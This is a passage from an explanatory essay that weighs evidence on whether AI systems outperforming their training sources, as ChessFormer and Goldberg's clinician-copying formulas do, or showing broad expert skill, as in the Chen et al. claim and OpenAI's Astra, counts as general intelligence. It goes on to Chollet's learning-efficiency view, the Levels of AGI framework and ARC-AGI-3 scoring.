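The average gain from the lowest temperature is 2.15 percentage points, but Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helps a good deal in relatively few positions. In some, the expected improvement is more than five points. In one of their examples, a queen can capture either a bishop or a rook, but both captures lose the queen on the next turn. Some weak players make one of these captures anyway. At a low temperature, the model instead plays a move that wins a pawn and gives check.

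A gain of about two points could account for a rise of several hundred rating points because one bad blunder can lose a game, and the model made an average of 38 moves per game in this sample. As a rough illustration, a player who avoids such a blunder on 95 percent of moves gets through 38 moves without one about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent for a player who avoids it on 98 percent of moves.

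The table also shows how far the model is from playing well. Even at its best setting, its move differs from Stockfish's first choice about 70 percent of the time, and its average chance of winning against an opponent rated around 1550 stays below half.

Voting is a less literal description of what happens in the middle of a game, where most positions occur only once in the data and have only one recorded move to count. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the model can pool what people did in similar positions. In their two-dimensional map of the model's internal states, positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together, although nobody had given the model those chances. A map like this can't show that the model uses the grouping to choose moves, so the argument that voting explains play at this stage depends on the experiment and not on the propositions.

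### Why the 1500 model did not improve

ChessFormer 1500 was rated only about as high as the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data weren't diverse enough for it to surpass them. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, which averaging removes, but that a player rated 1500 also lacks knowledge that a player rated 2000 has.

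To check this, the researchers measured how much people's moves varied in the same position. They used normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if people choose equally often among all the legal ones:

$$\frac{-\sum_y \bar f(y\mid x)\log_2 \bar f(y\mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal Y|}$$

The researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and kept positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left between 2,681 and 3,169 positions per dataset. As they had predicted, average entropy fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

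This is fairly weak evidence for the explanation. The comparison covers only three datasets, which differ in playing strength as well as variety. The positions come mostly from openings and endgames, but many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame. Entropy also doesn't distinguish useful variety from useless variety, because it rises when players make different mistakes but also when they choose among equally good openings, where a vote has nothing to correct.

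Another possibility is that a blindfold model of this size can't play much above 1500 whatever data it learns from, since all three models ended up around that rating. Maia 1, a different kind of neural network that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, also plays at around 1500, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues say this observation inspired their work. Training a much larger ChessFormer on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

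Other research does support the importance of diversity. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a varied team of Go programs beat a team made up of copies of one program, even though that program was stronger than any member of the varied team. Copies of the same program tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove.

For these reasons, the chess result is only limited evidence about outperforming real experts. The average Lichess player is rated around 1500, so the two successful models rose from well below average to about average. A 1500-rated player should score roughly 2 percent of the available points against the highest level of Stockfish in the experiment, which is rated about 2142. Better sources make fewer scattered mistakes that averaging could remove, and more of their remaining weaknesses come from things that none of them knows. Voting among grandmasters might still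 produce a steadier player than any one grandmaster, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

### The question-answering test

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect outside chess using SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. They took existing language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters and varied the temperature. They scored each answer on whether it matched the correct answer exactly, how much its words overlapped with the correct answer, and whether another language model judged the two to mean the same thing. Lower temperatures gave better scores.

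This shows that lowering the temperature can remove errors in language as well as in chess. It doesn't show transcendence, because the researchers didn't compare the models with their sources. That comparison would be hard to make, since the models learned from huge collections of text by people who never took the test. A model's score will rise at low temperatures whenever its most probable answer is right more often than a randomly drawn one, whether the model is far worse or far better than the people who wrote its data.

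### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copied

Psychologists found a similar effect decades before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula that imitates a clinician's judgments could be more accurate than the clinician. He reasoned that boredom, tiredness and distraction lead clinicians to judge the same case differently on different occasions, while a formula gives the same result every time.

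Goldberg used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged the same 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patient's scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

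For each clinician, he then fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scores with weights chosen to match that clinician's ratings as closely as possible. Like a chess model trained on moves alone, the formula used no information about which judgments were correct. Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

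The formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated in 25 of 29 cases (86 percent). The average clinician's correlation was 0.28 and the average formula's was 0.31. When Goldberg built the formulas from half the patients and tested them on the other half, they were still more accurate in 86 percent of comparisons. When he built them from only a tenth of the patients, they were more accurate in 72 percent.

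An equation from earlier research on judgment explains when this should happen:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

$R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the clinician's ratings, and $R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. $G$ is the agreement between those two weighted sums. $C$ captures any valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses, such as the significance of an unusual combination of scores. Replacing the clinician with the formula raises $R_s$ to 1, which removes the inconsistency but also loses whatever $C$ contributed.

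With Goldberg's averages ($G$ = 0.68, $R_e$ = 0.46, $R_s$ = 0.77 and $C$ = 0.08), the added consistency adds about 0.07 and the lost knowledge subtracts a little under 0.05. The formulas beat the clinicians by a small margin because inconsistency hurt the clinicians' accuracy more than their subtler insights helped it.

These formulas resemble the single noisy source in Proposition 3. Goldberg also did something closer to ChessFormer by averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and fitting a formula to the averages. The averaged ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and the formula at 0.33. Both beat the typical clinician, but the best clinician reached 0.39, so neither achieved transcendence.

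This seems to be because the clinicians shared some of their mistakes. The average of the 29 clinicians agreed with the best possible weighted sum only slightly more than the typical clinician did ($G$ = 0.72 versus 0.68). Averaging removed a lot of inconsistency but did little to correct the weights. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about how much some piece of information matters, a formula that copies them will reproduce it.

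The most accurate of the 29 individual formulas beat every clinician, with a correlation of 0.43. But Goldberg could identify it only because he had the diagnoses. He looked for another reliable sign of which clinician would yield the best formula and found none.

### How much the formulas learned from the clinicians

It is tempting to conclude that the formulas distilled the clinicians' expertise. Nine years later, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave a good reason for doubt. He and a colleague had compared formulas fitted to people's judgments with formulas whose weights they drew at random, keeping only the direction of each variable's effect. They also tried giving all the variables equal weight. These are the average correlations with the true outcomes:

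| What people judged | People | Formulas copying them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
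| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights copied from people, and equal weights did better in all five studies. Most of the advantage therefore came from combining the information consistently, and the exact weights people used added little or nothing. Dawes still saw a need for experts, because somebody had to know which variables mattered and whether a higher score was a good or bad sign. He thought people were good at choosing variables but bad at combining them.

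Dawes knew of one published exception. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. They were right 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent for the formulas that copied them. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, and 72 percent of the formulas then beat the loan officers they copied. So whether a formula beats the person it copies can depend on how the inputs are scaled.

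Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found the same general pattern. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for formulas that copied them. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks from 35 studies and left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn as they went. The formulas did better in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain of 0.07.

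The evidence is weaker for real experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate a gain of 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices, and the confidence interval for experts runs from –0.07 to 0.10, which includes zero. They found no clear evidence that expertise affects the gain, but a smaller gain for experts is what one would expect if experts are more consistent and leave less noise to remove. These averages also compare formulas with the people they copy, which is an easier test than beating the best person in a group.

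Nobody took these formulas for general intelligence. A weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores can outperform a trained psychologist at one diagnosis, but it can't do anything else. Goldberg saw the formulas mainly as a way to get slightly better decisions at lower cost while the experts did other work. ChessFormer is far more complicated, and it had to learn the rules of chess from lists of moves, which no regression could do. But it outperforms its sources for the same reason the formulas do, so its advantage is no better evidence of AGI.

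### What Zhang and colleagues say about AGI

In their broader impact statement, Zhang and colleagues note that groups worried about "superintelligent" AGI might cite their paper as evidence of a threat. They reply that they found no evidence that a low temperature leads to "novel abstract reasoning," only to "denoising of errors." They don't claim that imitation could never produce such reasoning. Their theory assumes that a model faces the same conditions in testing as in training, and they say that extending it to reasoning, or to combining skills in new ways, will require dropping that assumption.

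## The view that expert-level work across many fields is general intelligence

Unlike Goldberg's formulas, which could each do only one job, large language models can do many, and some researchers think this range is enough to make them generally intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the best-known version of this case in February 2026, in a comment in *Nature* titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". The four, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science, conclude that current language models are AGI "by reasonable standards".

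### Breadth and depth

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In a passage quoted in Feser's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), they refine this to require sufficient breadth and depth. The system must have abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and must perform strongly in them, not just superficially. Their examples of narrow intelligence are a calculator and a chess program, so ChessFormer would lack the required breadth however high its rating.

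Chen and colleagues don't say exactly how much ability is enough for general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognize clear cases without one, and that people are the clearest case. They therefore compare AI with an individual person. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

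Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with one person, yet they gave GPT-5 only 57 percent, because every missing ability lowers their total. Chen and colleagues tolerate gaps. They list four things that general intelligence doesn't require:

- Perfection. We don't expect every physicist to be as good as Einstein.
- Universality. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, but that doesn't count against people.
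- Similarity to humans. A system could be intelligent without working as a brain does.
- Superintelligence. No person far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, so it would be unfair to demand it of a machine.

The last item means that a system can be generally intelligent without outperforming its sources.

### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three levels rather than relying on a single test. The examples below come from Johnson and from a longer account in ZDNet Korea that two chatbots helped write.

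| Level | Examples | Chen and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Passing school exams, holding an adequate conversation, simple reasoning | Current models meet it |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, complex programming, dozens of languages | Current models meet it |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries, consistently beating the top experts in several fields | Would remove all doubt, but isn't necessary |

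Supporters of this view can cite an experiment from March 2025 as evidence for the lowest level. Judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 took it for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the real people for human.

A model that outperforms the people who produced its training data belongs at the superhuman level only if those people are top experts and it beats them in several fields. The table has no entry for beating amateur chess players.

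### Why range might count for more than a win

Outperforming people at one task is weak evidence of general intelligence because it may have a simple explanation specific to that task. ChessFormer played better than the people whose games it was trained on by averaging out their blunders, which is no evidence that it could understand a contract. A single system that does well in law, mathematics, programming and dozens of languages has a wider range than any individual. Its performance is harder to explain so simply, since the same explanation would have to apply to every field.

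Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives a reason why training on text might produce general intelligence. Musser reports that he thinks predicting the next word requires a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so mastering language opens up an unlimited set of other tasks. He calls language "AGI-complete" and argued as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived. Musser points out that these abilities can be separate from language in people, since some who lose language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

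A model can outscore specialists on a mix of subjects without matching them in their own fields, as in the invented exam with a lawyer and a cryptographer. Adding subjects can widen the lead. Suppose a specialist scores 90 in one field and 20 in every other, while a model scores 80 in all of them. The model leads by an average of 42.5 points on an exam covering four fields and 53 on one covering ten, although its score in each field is the same. The argument from range therefore requires checking each field separately, as Chen and colleagues' definition does.

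A reader of Leiter Reports, the philosophy blog that published *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), raised a different objection. The reader wrote that the intelligence belongs to the people whose work the software aggregates, not to the software. A model could indeed get its range by answering each question as the relevant specialist would, adding nothing to what the specialists knew. But where a skill came from doesn't determine whether the model has it. Lawyers also learned the law from other people, and we don't usually give their teachers all the credit when they win a case.

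Another reader thought the comparison unfair because models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The reader likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is right if intelligence means what a system can do now, but it doesn't answer the objection if intelligence means the ability to learn, as it does for ARC Prize.

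### A library has breadth too

Broad and deep content is not enough to make something intelligent. A large library covers law, mathematics, programming and dozens of languages in more depth than any reader could absorb, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. Proponents of this view therefore have to identify something that language models do and libraries don't.

People who hold this view usually distinguish a language model from a library by the model's ability to attempt new problems. Someone with a new equation has to find the right method in the library's books and apply it, while a model can attempt the equation directly. Models have reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which uses new problems every year.

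The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a stronger version of the objection in the comments at Daily Nous. He described a look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. The table could handle any task, even a new one, that involves typing questions and reading answers, but only by retrieving replies. In Maudlin's view, the intelligence would belong entirely to the people who wrote the table.

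Nobody could build a table that stores a reply for every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if only ten continuations made sense at each step, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> sensible texts, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real model must therefore work out most of its answers from something more compact.

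Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, because he uses the table to show that good answers don't *by definition* amount to intelligence. He is right, and this is a problem for a definition that mentions only which tasks a system can do. It is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues' claim about evidence, because answers can be strong evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it, if we have ruled out tables and other ways of faking good answers.

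Handling unseen problems isn't enough for general intelligence. ChessFormer faces new positions in nearly every game, but it clearly isn't generally intelligent, since it only plays chess. A library has the range ChessFormer lacks but can't handle new problems. The affirmative case depends on language models having both range and the ability to handle new problems, so it matters how new the problems are.

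### Whether models only recombine their training data

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and should therefore fail on new problems. According to ZDNet Korea, Chen and colleagues reply that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems and that training them on programming improves their reasoning in other areas. They also argue that critics who demand a discovery on the scale of Einstein's relativity are asking for something almost no person has achieved.

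The point about programming is the most useful reply to the library comparison. Buying more programming books doesn't improve a library's mathematics section. If practice in one field improves a model's performance in another, the model must have learned something the two fields share.

It is harder to judge whether a problem is new. Readers of Leiter Reports quote a paper on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which several supposedly new AI solutions turned out to be in the literature already. Some argued that models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. One of them added that most human work, including most science, is also interpolation. Another replied that the distinction hardly works for language models, because texts can differ in so many ways that almost every new input falls outside the training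 examples on some measure, and nobody knows exactly what the training data covers.

Chen and colleagues also complain that whenever a model succeeds, critics who make the parrot objection predict that it will fail at the next step. The complaint is fair when critics won't say in advance what would change their minds, but it doesn't show that models will succeed at the next step.

The training data may also omit part of what experts know. Brian Leiter, the philosopher of law who runs the blog, reports that law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges sometimes decide partly on policy or political grounds but mention only legal reasons in their opinions. A model trained on those opinions would miss the other reasons. One reader called this ignorance, which is different from a lack of intelligence. Even so, a system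 that has learned only the official reasons hasn't matched the specialists' depth.

### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues argue that several other objections are about things intelligence doesn't need. One objection is that AI models have no model of the world. They answer that having one only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different, and AI models can predict that a glass dropped on a tile floor will break and a pillow won't. Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. They respond with the example of physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

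Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that the initial definition refers to nearly all the cognitive tasks that *humans* can do, yet when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement a human-centered bias. They need a reason for using human abilities as the standard in some cases but not in others.

Chen and colleagues concede that present models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Will Conner, writing at Daily Nous, objected that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues merely assert the opposite by comparing models to an oracle. The best-known definition of AGI in the industry, in OpenAI's Charter, requires a highly autonomous system. An oracle that answered every question perfectly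 could therefore be AGI for Chen and colleagues but not under the Charter.

### Published replies

*Nature* later published two critical replies. A longer version of one, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that success on tests isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because developers can train models on the tests or on very similar material, and the models may then fail when conditions change slightly. It also argues that Chen and colleagues weakened the original meaning of AGI, which emphasized coping with novelty.

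Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behavior can hide different processes. But the difference was visible in behavior once confidence was measured as well as verdicts, so the experiment is a stronger argument for more demanding tests than against judging intelligence by performance.

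Their evidence that AI can reliably do only a small share of the tasks in a typical job is dated, since it comes from 2023 studies. Small productivity gains could also reflect companies' slow adoption of AI rather than limits on what it can do. They also say that models struggle with long tasks, but Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Their doubts about reliability are harder to answer. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how a system can beat people at advanced mathematics and then sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. If a person did that, we would wonder whether they understood the advanced work.

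In *AI and the human mind*, the other reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models. Vannacci argues that we explain human behavior by intelligence because we don't fully understand how minds produce it and have no other explanation. On this view, we do have one for language models, because we know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

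If a system can't be intelligent when its mechanism accounts for its output, then no computer program could be intelligent, and a complete theory of the brain would show that people aren't either. "Token prediction" describes what a model does without explaining how it finds the right token. Bergen says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Feser makes a related philosophical objection. He argues that computers are designed only to simulate intelligence, much as stage magicians only simulate magic. A definition based on tasks, he says, fits both real and simulated intelligence, just as "yellow metal" fits both gold and pyrite. If he is right, no score could establish AGI. But his argument doesn't settle whether a machine could do most people's jobs, which is the Charter's criterion.

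Others doubt that the question has a single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same field. This mixed picture fits the evidence better than a plain yes or no. It also makes "sufficient" breadth and depth harder to define, because a person's strengths don't reliably predict a model's weaknesses.

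### OpenAI's claim about Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, he predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and said that "it might be about this model". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

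He was more careful when reporters pressed him. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that he avoided saying whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI and said that AGI has no sharp, mathematically measurable threshold. He offered no proof. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, and that OpenAI's launch page doesn't call it that. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly described AGI as "a very poorly defined term" only days earlier.

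Blick summarizes Brockman's argument as one based on range, since one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software as people. Chen and colleagues make a similar case, but range alone does not meet the standard in OpenAI's own Charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work. Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks in real software, up from 53.6 percent for its predecessor. This shows progress, but without a score for professionals on the same tasks, it does not show that Astra outperforms them. Goldstuck points out that, according to OpenAI, the model "waits for your input" before a consequential decision. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means people still direct some of the work.

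Brockman's statement is best read as an informed opinion from someone with early access to Astra and a large commercial interest in it. He didn't name a test that the model had passed or one that would have changed his mind.

### What the survey of researchers measured

Many researchers seem to disagree with this view. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed leading researchers about the prospects for AGI. ZDNet Korea reports that 76 percent doubted that scaling up current methods would reach human-level AI. Chen and colleagues attribute this disagreement to unclear definitions, fear of being displaced and commercial interests.

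The survey asked for a forecast about whether larger versions of existing methods would produce AGI, while Chen and colleagues make a claim about systems that already exist. The respondents also had not seen the models of 2026. A researcher could accept everything Chen and colleagues say about what models can do and still agree with the 76 percent, if that researcher defines AGI as a machine that learns a new job as a person does. The forecast also would not be wrong if AGI arrived through a new method.

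The survey is still somewhat relevant to the argument. The 76 percent of researchers who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI presumably thought that the systems of early 2025 hadn't reached it, so they were using the term for something more than those systems could do. But we can't tell from that figure what they thought was missing. Testing Chen and colleagues' claim would require asking researchers which abilities general intelligence requires and which of them current models lack.

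## The view that general intelligence shows only on unfamiliar tasks

Chess programs have long outplayed every human, and they can't do anything except play chess. People who doubt that beating experts shows general intelligence usually start with this example. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) became superhuman at several board games, but Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that he knew of no use for it outside board games. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else.

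AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but it can't do unrelated tasks such as reading a contract.

In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a machine would need a broad range of abilities to master chess. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, so a machine that mastered it would seem to need all of them. Chollet replies that people do use these abilities to play chess, but a program can take shortcuts that people can't. Deep Blue won, but neither the program nor what its builders had learned from making it carried over to anything except similar board games.

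These examples prove that superhuman skill can exist without general ability, but not that this is the case in language models, which can at least attempt almost any task that involves text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* itself describes a clear trend toward flexible, generalist systems. Skeptics therefore need a reason to doubt that high scores from a system with a wide range are evidence of general ability, and Chollet offers one.

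### Buying skill with data

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that a test score reflects a system's prior knowledge and amount of training as well as its ability to learn. Developers can therefore achieve a high score without improving that ability, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data.

A programmer could build knowledge into a chatbot by writing an answer to every question it might receive. Chollet credits the intelligence to the programmer, as Maudlin does to whoever wrote the answers in his look-up table.

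For the other method, he imagines a program that stores situations together with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. Given unlimited training data, this program could master any video game, but its ability to generalize would not improve, so the practice would not help it with a different kind of task.

His real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

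Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for how many kinds of task the system can learn, how much it knew beforehand, how much practice it needed and how far the tasks differ from those it has encountered before. A fair test must also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise prepare the system for it.

Suppose two people reach the same level at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. By this definition, the first learned far more intelligently, provided that neither knew similar games. We rarely check how much practice a strong human chess player needed. Nobody is born knowing chess or lives long enough to practice for 45,000 years, so the player must be a fairly efficient learner. A machine's score doesn't support the same conclusion, because the machine may have had built-in knowledge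 of the game or that much practice.

ChessFormer does badly by this measure. Its training games came from a collection of about one billion, and a person playing one game every ten minutes would need about 19,000 years to play that many games.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Under a strict reading of Chollet's definition, a retired engineer who no longer picks up new skills but still solves hard problems in her own field would get little credit for intelligence.

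Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. An accounting firm, for example, has little reason to care how many ledgers a model read before it could do bookkeeping. But predicting whether that model could take up a job nobody trained it for requires knowing how it learns.

### Separating level from breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the "Levels of AGI" grid, which gives narrow and general systems separate columns. These are its five levels of AI, with the examples they chose in 2023:

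| Level | Compared with adults who have the skill | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar models |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
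| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so one outstanding result doesn't raise its rating. They rated ChatGPT as Emerging, even though it wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, because it did worse on most other tasks. They also argue that being able to attempt many kinds of task isn't enough, since a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't yet a capable generalist.

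ChessFormer would probably count as a Competent narrow system, because it plays about as well as the average player on Lichess. Outplaying the people whose games it was trained on raised its level as a narrow system, but no further improvement at chess could make it a general one.

Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new skills as a key prerequisite for generality. Their view is close to Chollet's, although they grade systems by what they can do and he grades them by how efficiently they learn.

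Classifying AI systems as either "narrow" or "general" is a crude way to measure breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this choice and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. For example, a chatbot that writes, translates and programs but can't remember last week's instructions fits neither category well.

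Hendrycks and colleagues divide breadth more finely. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on mental tests, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Each of ten broad abilities is worth ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
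| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored highest on knowledge, language and mathematics, which training text covers extensively. The lowest score was zero, for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A person with this gap could give a client expert advice but would need to be briefed about the client again the next day.

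GPT-5 improved most in on-the-spot reasoning, which is solving new problems without relying only on familiar methods. That makes it the ability closest to what Chollet means by intelligence. The score for it rose from 0 to 7 in two years, which counts against the idea that language models improve only by storing more knowledge.

Only 20 of the 100 points, those for on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, directly concern new problems or new learning. A system could score 90 without being able to store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100, but anyone who quotes only the total hides a gap that would disqualify a person from most jobs.

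*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels of AGI, argues that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded, has taken such comparisons more seriously than most, and its latest test is the best available check on whether machines can handle unfamiliar tasks.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a system

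ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to experiment to learn how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. An easy first level introduces the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

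The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They require only very basic ideas, for instance that objects persist, fall and bounce. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games, which it deliberately made unlike the 25 public ones.

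For each level, the score compares the number of actions the system took, *a*, with the number a typical successful human tester took, *h*:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A cap limits the credit for beating people. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human tester gets 25 percent for the level. The software stops the system at five times as many actions, which would earn 4 percent. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game, a system that solves the first two levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 20 percent.

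ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore describes what people can do as a group. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

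### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the paper's April revision. Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models scored between 0.10 and 0.40 percent. This looked like strong support for Chollet, because models that wrote software and solved hard mathematics could barely begin a game that ordinary people finished in minutes.

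In July, ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16 percent. The score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as how many levels it finishes, so Opus 5 could have earned it by finishing every level of every game with about 1.8 times as many actions as the human testers.

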